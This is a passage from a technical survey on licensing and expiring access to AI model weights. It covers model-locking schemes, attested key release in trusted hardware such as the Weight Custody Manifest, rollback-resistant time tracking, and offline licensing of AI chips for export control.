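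In their experiments, a network that sorted images into 100 categories fell from 81.4 percent accuracy to 1.2 percent without the key, which is about as good as guessing. A language model that sorted news articles into four categories fell from 87.2 percent to 25.3 percent.

AdaLoc is mainly meant to keep the lock working when the owner updates the model. Earlier locks were designed for weights that never change, and further training often made the locked model usable without its key. AdaLoc avoids this by restricting training to the weights in the key. Wang and colleagues tested it by locking an image network and then training it for new tasks. The results for the 100-category task were as follows.

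| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

Training only 5 percent of the weights usually worked about as well as training all of them. On a tweet sentiment task, however, one language model reached 66.2 percent instead of 74.5 percent. Wang and colleagues also simulated attackers who retrained the locked network with up to a fifth of the original data and got no more than 28.3 percent accuracy on any of three image tasks. All the tests used models that sort inputs into categories. The team leaves models that generate text to future work, along with replacing and revoking keys.

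AdaLoc protects against someone who has the locked model but has never had the key. A customer who unlocks it once has the complete original weights in memory, unless special hardware hides them. The owner can change the key with each update so that the old key won't open the new version, but the old key still unlocks the old file. The key is also large. If 5 percent of the weights were enough for a 60-gigabyte language model, the key would be about 3 gigabytes, compared with 32 bytes for a secret in a time-bound scheme.

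Other locks also leave the customer with something they can keep. In the scheme of Song and colleagues, a set of secret numbers makes the protected model usable. The owner encrypts the same numbers separately for each customer, so a customer who extracts them during one authorised use no longer needs their own credential. *LoREnc* (2026) protects a general model that a developer has specialised with an adapter. An authorised customer can reconstruct the sum of the general weights and the adapter but never gets the general weights alone. That sum is the specialised model the customer has licensed, and if they can see it while the model is running, they can save it.

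Two other methods lock particular abilities, which makes them more like access tiers. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a model whose weights anyone can download and use for general tasks. A secret key specifies how to rearrange a small part of the weights to unlock the restricted abilities. The customer then has both the weights and the key, and neither expires.

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts groups of neurons according to the tasks they are needed for. A hospital, for example, could decrypt the neurons for medical diagnosis but not those for writing code. In tests, accuracy stayed below 25 percent on unauthorised tasks and fell by less than 2 percent on authorised ones. As in a secure time-bound scheme, customers can't pool their keys to unlock a task that none of them is authorised to use.

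With SecNeuron, a developer can change a customer's permissions by exchanging a few bytes of key material, without sending the model again. The paper suggests that a device could use this to switch off certain abilities when a child is using the device. Removing an ability is harder than adding one, which only requires sending a key, because the device must also discard neurons it has already decrypted, and a customer who controls the device can keep them. SecNeuron leaves preventing the theft of decrypted weights to other protections, such as trusted execution environments.

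### Permission for every use

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, set a more ambitious goal. They want customers to be able to run a model on their own machines but get good answers only if the owner has approved each input. For an input x, the customer sends the owner a short code h(x), which need not reveal x itself. The owner uses a secret key k to compute a token

p = σ(h(x), k)

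that works only for this input. With the right token, the model's answer must be close to the original model's. With any other token, it must be clearly worse.

Cheng and colleagues require that an attacker who can read and change every weight, and who has collected a number of authorised answers, still can't build a separate model that answers new inputs well or forge a token for a new input. If a model met these requirements, a customer would need a new token for each new input, even after an authorised use. The owner could end access at any time by issuing no more tokens. But the customer would have to contact the owner about every new input, and so would lose the offline use that makes time-bound schemes attractive.

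It isn't enough to put a token check in front of the model, because an attacker who can see the program can remove the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want it woven so deeply into the computation that removing it would destroy what the model has learned. They prove three results about how far this can go:

- No such model is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers eventually reveal enough to reconstruct the model's behaviour.
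- A secure version is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the type of model in question. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of equal size that always give the same outputs.
- The owner must limit the number of authorised answers. An attacker can train a good copy with a number of answers proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error allowed in the copy, and δ is the chance of failure. Halving the allowed error takes roughly four times as many answers.

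They then compare several practical approaches. The last column of the table is an inference from how each one works.

| Approach | Security depends on | Extra computation | What the customer has after one authorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | The difficulty of reverse engineering | Almost none | The whole model, with a hidden token check |
| Trusted execution environment | The hardware and its manufacturer | Moderate | An answer and encrypted weights |
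| Homomorphic encryption | Standard cryptographic assumptions | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | An answer and encrypted weights |
| OML 1.0 | Financial penalties | Almost none | A complete working model |

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The customer would run the encrypted model and get an encrypted answer, which only the owner could decrypt. This would keep the weights secret from the customer, but Cheng and colleagues consider it infeasible for full-scale language models. They also describe a hybrid that uses strong protection for a small, essential part of the model and obfuscation for the rest.

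OML 1.0, the version they built, detects unauthorised use only after it happens. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to certain secret questions, called fingerprints. A company that hosts the model puts down a deposit and promises to report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to the company's public service. If the service gives the secret response but the company hasn't reported that use, the company loses money from its deposit.

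If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, n independent checks will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For a company that hides 5 percent of its queries, 100 checks give a 99.4 percent chance of detection. Cheng and colleagues found that they could put about 1,000 fingerprints into a model with seven billion weights with hardly any loss of accuracy. But inspectors can only test services they can reach, so they wouldn't notice a customer who kept using the model privately after the licence ended.

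Weights can expire only if the customer's machine can compute with them without the customer being able to copy them. Otherwise, a period key controls only when the customer can first decrypt the model. Of the approaches in the table, homomorphic encryption is too slow for large models, and obfuscation and OML 1.0 give the customer the weights. That leaves trusted execution environments, where access can end only if the hardware also stops using the weights it has already decrypted.

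## Releasing weight keys only to attested hardware

A trusted execution environment could let a customer run a model on their own machine without being able to read the memory that holds the weights. Several companies now propose to deliver confidential models this way. The developer sends an encrypted model file, and a key-release service supplies the key only after the customer's machine proves which software it is running.

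The intended customers want to keep their data in-house. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture, a template for companies that build systems with protected hardware, describes most current arrangements as a compromise. If the developer runs the model as a hosted service, the weights stay secret but the customer has to send its data to the developer. If the customer downloads open weights, the data stays in-house but anyone can copy the model. With protected hardware, the customer wouldn't see the weights and the developer wouldn't see the data.

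### From an encrypted file to a running model

The most detailed public account of the design is probably *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper covers both rented cloud servers and customers' own machines. The design relies on three properties of a trusted execution environment. Software outside the environment, including the operating system, can't read its memory. Debugging tools, which normally let an administrator pause a program and inspect its data, don't work inside it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which software is running.

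An attestation identifies software by its measurements, which are hashes of the program and of the system software that started it. Changing a single byte of the program changes its hash. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to extract, and others can check the signature against certificates they already trust.

Delivering a model then takes six steps:

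1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and wraps the data key under a second key, which stays in the key-release service. The encrypted file can go into ordinary storage.
2. The customer's machine starts a trusted execution environment containing a loader program, and passes the encrypted file to it.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the loader's measurements and the public key.
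4. The loader sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key-release service, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it under the loader's public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key, decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and runs the model.

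All the messages pass through software that the customer controls, so without the temporary keys, a customer could run the approved loader, forward its attestation to the service, and read the data key in the reply. The temporary keys prevent this because only the loader has the private key needed to read the data key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as a change from knowing a key to being authorised under a policy. This suggests that some problems of time-bound schemes would disappear. Forty customers with identical licences would have no shared secret to leak or resell, and customers would have no keys to pool.

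The loader is not secret and customers could reverse-engineer it, so it must not contain any of the developer's keys. It doesn't need to contain a particular model either, so one loader can serve many models and the parties have less code to review.

Large models complicate the design because they run on graphics processors or other accelerators separate from the main processor. Some newer accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected environments. The key can then go straight to the accelerator, or a protected program on the main processor can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no protected environment, the main processor can still block every program except the protected one from using it, but the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this approach is not completely secure.

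They leave connections between accelerators out of scope. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, far more than one accelerator can hold, so a developer of the largest models would also have to secure those connections.

### Where the key-release service runs

Whoever controls the key-release service can potentially decrypt the model, so the developer has to choose carefully where to locate the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three options.

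If the model runs in a cloud data centre, the developer can use the cloud company's key management service. This option is the easiest to set up because such services can often check attestations already. However, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights and decrypt them by editing the release policy. The cloud company could also bypass the policy.

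The developer can instead run the service on its own machine. The cloud company then has no policy to edit, but requests have to cross an outside network, and the developer has to write the software that checks attestations. If that software checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker could replace the loader with a malicious program and still receive the key.

The third option is to put the service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) effectively requires this for models at its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run without interruption to avoid losing the key. If the service ran on a customer's own machine,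 the developer would presumably find it harder to end a licence, because it would no longer operate the service that can refuse a key.

For particularly risky models, the paper suggests keeping the service disconnected until someone needs to load the weights. That would work well for a model that a customer loads twice a year, but not for one that needs a new authorisation every day.

### Failures that don't require breaking the hardware

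Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between risks in a system's underlying components, such as chips, drivers and ciphers, and risks that its builders introduce. The second kind matters a great deal for expiring access because a single mistake by the builders can let a customer copy the plaintext weights. The customer would still have that copy after the key-release service stopped releasing keys.

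The approved program may have a bug. It processes inputs from a machine that the attacker controls, and it usually comes with a lot of other software, possibly including an operating system and a machine-learning library such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of these could let the attacker run their own code next to the decrypted weights. The system might also accept an environment in debug mode, which lets an attacker inspect its memory.

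When a developer fixes a flaw in its loader, it also has to remove the old version's measurements from the release policy as soon as it withdraws that version. Otherwise, an attacker can install the old version, obtain a genuine attestation for it, receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

Compiling the program creates another risk. A customer who reads the source code can't tell whether the developer compiled exactly that code or added a function that sends out the customer's data. If somebody else compiles it, the developer can't tell whether they changed it either. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Each party can then build the program and compare the result with the published version.

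Encrypting such large files can also cause problems because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data per key. AES-GCM, a widely used method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message, only a little more than the 60-gigabyte model. CryptoTensors avoids this limit by encrypting each matrix separately.

### Who gets access to what

NVIDIA's architecture puts a whole virtual machine, including the operating system and model server, inside the protected boundary. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires this boundary to include every component that can access plaintext weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results. Existing model servers such as vLLM can run inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that protecting an entire virtual machine exposes more software to attack than protecting a smaller program would.

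NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes what each party controls and what the system must keep from that party. The table shows the parties most relevant to model licences.

| Party | What it controls | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software image and the key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer who owns the data | Which data enters, and what the system may log or keep | Plaintext weights, model keys or details of the model |
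| Platform operator | The machines, firmware, network and storage | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The attestation and measurement tools | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Key-release authority | The list of approved measurements and the release service | Administration of the machines, by default |

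A customer that runs a model in its own data centre may be both the data owner and the platform operator. It can switch off the machine, block the network or refuse to start the software. NVIDIA doesn't try to prevent this, and it hardly matters for a licence, because the customer would only be cutting off its own access to the model.

The architecture is meant to stop an administrator from reading protected memory, copying plaintext weights from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. NVIDIA lists several threats that it does not cover:

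- a malicious software image from the model provider
- vulnerable code inside the protected machine
- an application that logs the customer's data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through effects such as timing or patterns of memory use
- physical attacks on the hardware

The last two exclusions are more serious on a customer's premises than in a guarded cloud data centre. A customer who wants to keep a model after the licence ends may have months to work on the machine in their own building. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that physical attacks on this kind of hardware have been documented.

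Even if the hardware works perfectly, a compromised key-release administrator could approve the measurements of a program that exports the weights. The service would then send that program the key.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest is the proposal that deals most directly with ending access. It is a draft open standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains how it works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

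A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of the approved software and the evidence that the hardware must supply. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign it.

Before a customer's machine loads the model, the service sends it a fresh, single-use challenge that the attestation must include. Otherwise, a customer could record an attestation while running the approved software, install something else, and then submit the recording. The attestation also includes a temporary public key, as in the design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The policy can require separate evidence from the graphics processor. The service checks the certificates, signatures, measurements, freshness and any revocations. If every check passes, it encrypts the model key to the temporary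 public key so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

The service also has to know beforehand which manifest to apply. Anyone can write a manifest with lax conditions and sign it, and a valid signature shows only who signed. In OPAQUE's example, the service therefore stores the identity of the approved manifest and doesn't accept one just because the customer's machine supplies it.

After the first release, the program has to renew its authorisation at regular intervals. If it fails to renew in time, the standard requires it to stop serving the model and wipe its key. Time-bound key assignment has no equivalent requirement. With the manifest, a program that the developer has approved holds the decrypted model and can stop running it.

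It will do so only if its developers implemented the rule properly. Siddique warns that they have to connect the renewal mechanism to the code that answers requests and to a suitable source of time. He adds that changing a status variable in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The same presumably applies to the plaintext weights, which are much larger than the key and may be spread over several graphics processors.

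Renewal also lets the developer revoke one customer's access early by refusing the next renewal, without changing anything for the others. But an outage of the renewal service can shut out paying customers. With daily renewals, an outage of more than a day would stop every copy of the model. Weekly renewals would allow for a longer outage but make revocation slower.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model owner controls the key-release service, and only software policies restrain them, they can decrypt the weights once they obtain the encrypted file. By that reasoning, a developer shouldn't let a customer control the service unless it runs in protected hardware.

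#### Tests and demonstrations

OPAQUE released the standard as a developer preview, with reference software and 91 conformance tests. The tests are divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. They cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, the program's behaviour after release, and the records that link a modified model to its original. The reference software passes all the tests, but they use synthetic certificates instead of real ones from chip makers, and they skip the cryptographic checks on graphics processors.

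The public demonstration runs the service and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. Siddique first submitted the approved measurement, and the service released the key. He then submitted a different measurement, as if somebody had modified the software, and the service refused. This shows that the code applies the policy correctly to these two inputs, but it doesn't test whether the hardware can keep a key secret, because the demonstration uses no such hardware.

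Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE also ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. These runs are better evidence that the protocol works with real attestations, but they provide little evidence about whether it withstands a customer who attacks a machine in their own building.

In October 2026, Anthropic, a leading model developer, took over OPAQUE's team, including people who had worked on running confidential weights on other companies' machines. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, calls this an acquisition, while 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, reports that the team moved to Anthropic and that OPAQUE was preparing to close.

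### Trusting hardware instead of the customer's arithmetic

In a time-bound scheme, the customer holds the secrets, and the proofs assume that customers will do anything they can with them. With attested key release, the holder is in effect a program that the developer has approved and expects to follow the rules. The hardware has to prevent the customer from interfering with that program.

This changes almost everything the developer and the customer have to rely on. The comparison below is an inference from the published designs, which don't discuss time-bound schemes.

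| | Time-bound key assignment | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that must be honest and competent | The issuer | The hardware maker, the authors of the approved software and the operator of the key-release service |
| Customer's machine | Any computer | Approved hardware running approved software |
| Contact after delivery | None, unless the public table changes | At every key release and every renewal |
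| What the customer can copy | Their secret, the period keys and the plaintext weights | The encrypted weights |
| Ending access early | Replace the keys and update the other customers | Refuse the next release or renewal |
| Basis for confidence | A proof from a stated cryptographic assumption | Tests, audits and the security of many separate components |
| If the developer's servers disappear | The customer keeps access to what they have paid for | The model stops when the authorisation lapses |

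The time-bound schemes have a narrower guarantee than attested hardware, but the evidence for it is much stronger. No single security proof covers an attested system's processors, firmware, drivers, certificates, model server and release policy together. Attestation and key delivery also rely on public-key cryptography, which some time-bound schemes can avoid.

The narrower guarantee isn't very useful for a complete file of weights, though, so a developer that cares about expiry would probably have to accept the longer list of assumptions.

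A dishonest operator of the key-release service can undermine the whole system, as a dishonest issuer can in a time-bound scheme, because the hardware protects the developer only from its customers.

### Would period keys still be useful?

If a program already has to contact a server for each authorisation, the server can check the date, the customer's tier and payments, and whether the developer has withdrawn the software the customer is running. Derived period keys would add very little to these checks.

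The main advantage of time-bound hierarchical key assignment schemes is that a customer can derive many keys from one short secret, but a server that sends one key at a time doesn't need this. Even if it sent a customer a year of daily keys at once, they would take up only 11,680 bytes, or about 35 kilobytes for three tiers, which is tiny compared with the model.

Separate keys can still be worthwhile when the developer releases new versions, but the developer only has to choose a random data key for each version. The key-release service can store these keys and control which customers may have them, without deriving any key from another.

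Derived keys might even do some harm in a system that is always online. Suppose an attacker breaks into the protected memory on the first day of a 90-day licence. If the server releases one key a day, the attacker gets only that day's key. If the memory holds a secret for the whole interval, the attacker can compute all 90 keys, and the developer has to replace the remaining 89 to keep later content safe. This difference disappears if the developer encrypts the same weights under every key, since the attacker then needs only one key.

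### Sites without a connection

Period keys are easier to justify where a machine can't reach the server. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) discusses models that run in places such as factories, hospitals and vehicles. Like the Weight Custody Manifest, it treats the release of a key as a renewable lease. It argues that the lease should expire when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state, because a system can change after passing its first check.

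A disconnected machine can't send fresh evidence to a remote service. Microsoft says that disconnected sites can't rely on live policy updates or revocation and have to verify and enforce the rules locally. It recommends running risky operations only on hardware that can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence, and otherwise postponing them or repeating the checks. Guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that local AI keeps working when the connection fails, but that working offline can delay patches and oversight. For example, an isolated machine might keep running a loader version that the developer withdrew months ago.

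A factory on an isolated network might have a 12-month licence and receive a new version of a model on disc every month. If a server released a separate key for each version, someone would have to arrange a connection or carry messages in and out 12 times. With a time-bound scheme, the factory would need one secret at the start and could derive the key for each new disc itself. If the secret went only to attested hardware, the customer also couldn't publish it or copy the decrypted weights unless the hardware's protections were broken. None of the companies proposing attested key release describes a system that combines the two, so this is only an argument about what each would contribute.

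Even here, the server could release all 12 monthly keys at the start. They would take up 384 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the two nodes of a binary tree that cover the same 12 months. The gap widens with shorter periods and more tiers. Hourly keys for three tiers over a year would take up about 841 kilobytes, compared with at most 2.5 kilobytes using a separate tree for each tier. The saving could matter if the secrets had to fit on a smart card or a small security chip, but it would make no practical difference to a server that has already loaded 60 gigabytes of weights.

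Neither the list nor the tree would let the developer revoke the factory's access in the sixth month. Neither would stop the twelfth version of the model from working when the licence ends. The program in the protected environment has to enforce that end date. Without a server to refuse its next renewal, the program needs another way to determine the date, because the customer may control the machine's clock.

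## Clocks, counters and protection against rollback

A customer in a time-bound scheme doesn't need to know the date. Atallah and colleagues point out that the provider can put the number of the current period in the public table, which customers consult anyway, so the two sides don't have to synchronise their clocks. The number only tells customers which key to compute. A customer with a licence for days 91 to 180 can't compute the key for day 181, whatever date they set on their computer's clock.

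A program that already holds decrypted weights must detect when day 180 ends. If it relies only on the machine's clock, the customer can set the clock back. The program could save the latest date it has read and stop running whenever the clock shows an earlier one, but the customer can copy the disk on day 100, restore the copy on day 181 and set the clock to match. Encrypting or signing the saved date doesn't prevent this rollback, because the copy from day 100 also has a valid signature. The program needs either memory that the customer can't restore to an earlier state or regular contact with someone else who keeps track of the time.

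### A record of time that only moves forward

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a key service at Google that erases keys when they expire. The service is part of a system that collects data from people's devices to learn how they use generative AI. Each device encrypts its data before uploading it and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. The key service runs in a trusted execution environment and gives decryption keys only to those programs, which also run in protected environments. Google's analysts see only combined statistics with random noise added.

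When a key expires, the service erases it from memory. After that, nobody can read the data encrypted under it, however many copies of the data exist. A program could accidentally keep information from that data readable by encrypting its results under a key that lasts longer. The service therefore won't give a program any input key that expires before the key for the program's output.

All of this requires the service to keep track of time. Cheu and colleagues say that a trusted source of time is difficult to get, especially for a service that handles many requests per second. Their system is meant to scale to billions of uploads a day. The service therefore reads the machine's ordinary, untrusted clock and keeps its own record of the time, which can move forward but never back. It uses this record to date new keys and to decide when to erase old ones.

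The record can still be wrong, because it comes from a clock that the operator controls. But Google has a good reason to keep the clock accurate. If the clock is far behind, new keys have already expired when the devices receive them, so the devices don't upload anything. If it is far ahead, the devices don't upload anything either, because the new keys aren't valid yet, and the service erases the keys for earlier uploads too soon.

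This incentive works only as long as the operator wants new data. If an operator had collected everything it needed by March 31 and then stopped the clock, devices would soon reject its new keys, but the service would keep the old ones because its record would never reach their expiry dates. This case is an inference, but it fits with Cheu and colleagues' description of the time limit as "best-effort" and its enforcement as not verifiable.

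A customer with an expiring model licence would be in the same position as that operator. They don't need uploads from anyone, so they would lose nothing by stopping the clock. Google's method is therefore much better suited to a key service run by the developer than to a program on the customer's own machine.

The service's protection against rollback is easier to transfer. The service keeps its keys and records together in the memory of several protected machines, which use the Raft protocol to keep their copies consistent. An operator could clear the records by restarting all the machines, but this would also destroy the keys.

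The records include usage counts because a policy can limit how many published results use a given upload. A program can compute its result before the use is counted, but the service releases the key to that result only after recording the use. At worst, a badly timed crash means that a use is counted without producing a result.

If every copy of the service fails at once, all the data encrypted under its keys becomes unreadable. That is probably acceptable for usage data that would expire soon anyway. A developer might also accept losing model keys, because it still has the original weights and can encrypt them again.

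### A chip licence measured in clock cycles

A chip without a reliable clock can still count how much work it has done. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses this for offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless its owner keeps obtaining new licences. The design is meant to help enforce US export controls, since a smuggled chip would run only until its last licence was used up. The licences come from a regulator rather than a model developer, and each one applies to everything the chip runs. But like a program that holds an expiring model, the chip has to enforce a limit against its own owner, possibly without a network connection.

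A licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs it with a private key. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, contains the matching public key. Whenever the chip starts or finishes an allowance, it does the following:

1. It looks for a stored licence with a genuine signature, the chip's own identity number, a reasonable allowance, and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
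2. If it finds none, it reports this and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it works. When the meter reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence numbers prevent them from using it twice on the same chip. In step 3, the chip records the licence number before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, the owner could cut the power before it recorded the number, and then use the licence again.

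Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip that runs continuously at 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles per second, uses these up in about 5.8 days. At 1 gigahertz, the licence lasts about 11.6 days.

An allowance of cycles therefore does not set an end date. Running the chip for 90 days at 2 gigahertz takes 16 of these licences, but an owner who slowed it to 1 gigahertz could make them last 185 days. The chip would do no more work in total, so this is hardly a problem for a regulator who wants to limit computing power, but it would be a bigger one for a developer who wants to withdraw a model on a particular day.

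The owner might also interfere with the meter. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's internal clocks and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. AI chips already have performance counters that record operations and memory use, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that users can reset these. A licensing system would need meters that users can't reset.

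### Counting with fuses

The owner must not be able to return the stored number of the last licence used to an earlier value. Ordinary flash memory doesn't prevent this, because an owner can copy its contents before using a licence and write them back afterwards. Petrie recommends eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not repair.

Chips already use this kind of memory to protect their firmware against rollback, by recording the oldest version they may start. Without such a record, an owner could install an old version that the manufacturer signed but that doesn't check for licences. Petrie concludes that NVIDIA's H100 probably has this kind of memory, because its documentation mentions rollback protection. It is less clear how much of that memory is free.

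Space matters because fuses are an inefficient way to count. A binary counter going from one to two changes from 01 to 10, which requires turning a 1 back into a 0, and a blown fuse can't be reset. The simplest alternative is to blow one more fuse for each licence, which O'Gara and colleagues call unary counting. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits and the example licence, a chip at 2 gigahertz could run for 579 days, or about 19 months, before it ran out of fuses. To last five years, it would need licences that each cover at least 18 days. Longer licences use fewer fuses but let a stolen chip run for longer.

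The remaining allowance changes too quickly to record in fuses, so in Petrie's design the chip loses it whenever the power goes off. An owner who restarts the chip after two days loses the other 3.8 days of the example licence, and the chip uses up another licence and another fuse. Saving the allowance in ordinary flash memory would avoid this, but the owner could then restore the same saved allowance repeatedly.

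Flash memory is slow to write and wears out, so a chip can't save its usage count after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues discuss compromises that use better-protected flash memory. The chip could save the count every hour, with a capacitor supplying enough power to save it once more when the electricity fails. Or it could add a fixed amount to the count at every start, so that owners who cut the power lose a little usage instead of gaining some.

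The chip cannot work out the date from any of these counters. An owner could therefore stockpile licences and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before sending more licences, the regulator could ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones.

O'Gara and colleagues also consider a real-time clock, which tracks the date even when the chip is off. A licence could then include an activation deadline. The clock would need constant power, perhaps from a battery inside a sealed enclosure. An owner might try to slow it by changing the temperature or tampering with the power supply. The chip could respond to suspicious sensor readings by deleting its licensing keys, but false alarms, even if rare for any single chip, would be a serious problem in a cluster of thousands.

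### Asking for a new licence at every start

Petrie describes a fallback for chips without suitable memory. When such a chip starts, it generates a request containing random data. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, who signs it and sends it back as a licence. The chip accepts only a reply to its latest request, so old licences don't work and the chip doesn't have to store a record of which ones it has used. The regulator keeps the records instead and can use its own clock to decide when to stop replying.

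The owner needs to contact the regulator at every start, but not necessarily over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that someone can carry a licence to an isolated machine on a physical drive.

A later design, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), makes this fallback the main method. It replaces the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each controls an essential function and requires its own licence, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on and generates a random 128-bit number that its next licence must match.

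Since it is hard to verify that a random number generator works properly, Petrie also describes a version that uses a stored counter. For daily licences over five years, each circuit would need about 2,000 bits of one-way memory, many more than an entire chip is likely to have spare, according to the 2024 paper. Writing to this memory takes a high voltage from outside the circuit, so an attacker who cut off that supply might stop the circuit from recording which licences it has used.

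With either version, a customer who loses permission can keep computing only until the current allowance runs out. If the allowance is one day of computing at full speed, running the chip at half speed makes it last two days. Very short licences would limit this, but Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that customers have time to restore a broken connection. The Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule involves the same compromise between fast revocation and tolerance for outages.

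### Offline licensing since 2024

Several groups took up the idea in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes time-limited operating licences that an authority can revoke by refusing to renew them. A milder version would leave a basic set of safe functions available without a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a plan for pausing the largest AI training runs worldwide.

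There has been less progress on building it. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support a firmware version within a year. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. It places on-chip metering and built-in off-switches in a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

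Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its processors, which shows that licensing can work commercially but not that it can withstand a determined owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes firmware licences on current chips as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", although security cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help.

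American lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips rather than disabling them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which is not yet law, would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips abroad by location or inventory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that would also allow periodic inspections, and objects that inspections must be unannounced to be effective.

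In *The Chip Security Act*, the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund supports the bill and quotes a clause saying that it doesn't require features "such as a kill switch". The group reads the clause as banning kill switches, but the quoted words would still allow a company to build one voluntarily.

Nvidia also announced on November 30 that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Tracking software can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't let a model developer make a chip stop working on a set date.

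Even a chip with offline licensing would not be enough to make a model expire, because a customer who could copy the plaintext weights could run them on an older chip that doesn't need licences. Petrie suggests that future licences might permit a chip to run only particular weights, but such licences would still restrict only the chips that check for them.

### Signing keys that can be used only once

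A licence issuer may also have state to protect, depending on how it signs licences. Petrie recommends that some of a chip's circuits use quantum-resistant cryptography. One option is a stateful hash-based signature, which NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2020 in SP 800-208, *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*. Under the rules in SP 800-208, keeping a single counter from going backwards can take a lot of work.

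The signer has a large supply of one-time keys, each of which can safely sign only one message. Each key consists of a few dozen hash chains. The signer keeps the start of each chain secret, and the public key depends on the ends. To sign a message, the signer hashes it, writes the result as a series of digits, and reveals one value from each chain. If a chain's digit is 6, for example, the signer reveals the value six steps along. Anyone can then hash that value the remaining number of times and check that they reach the correct end.

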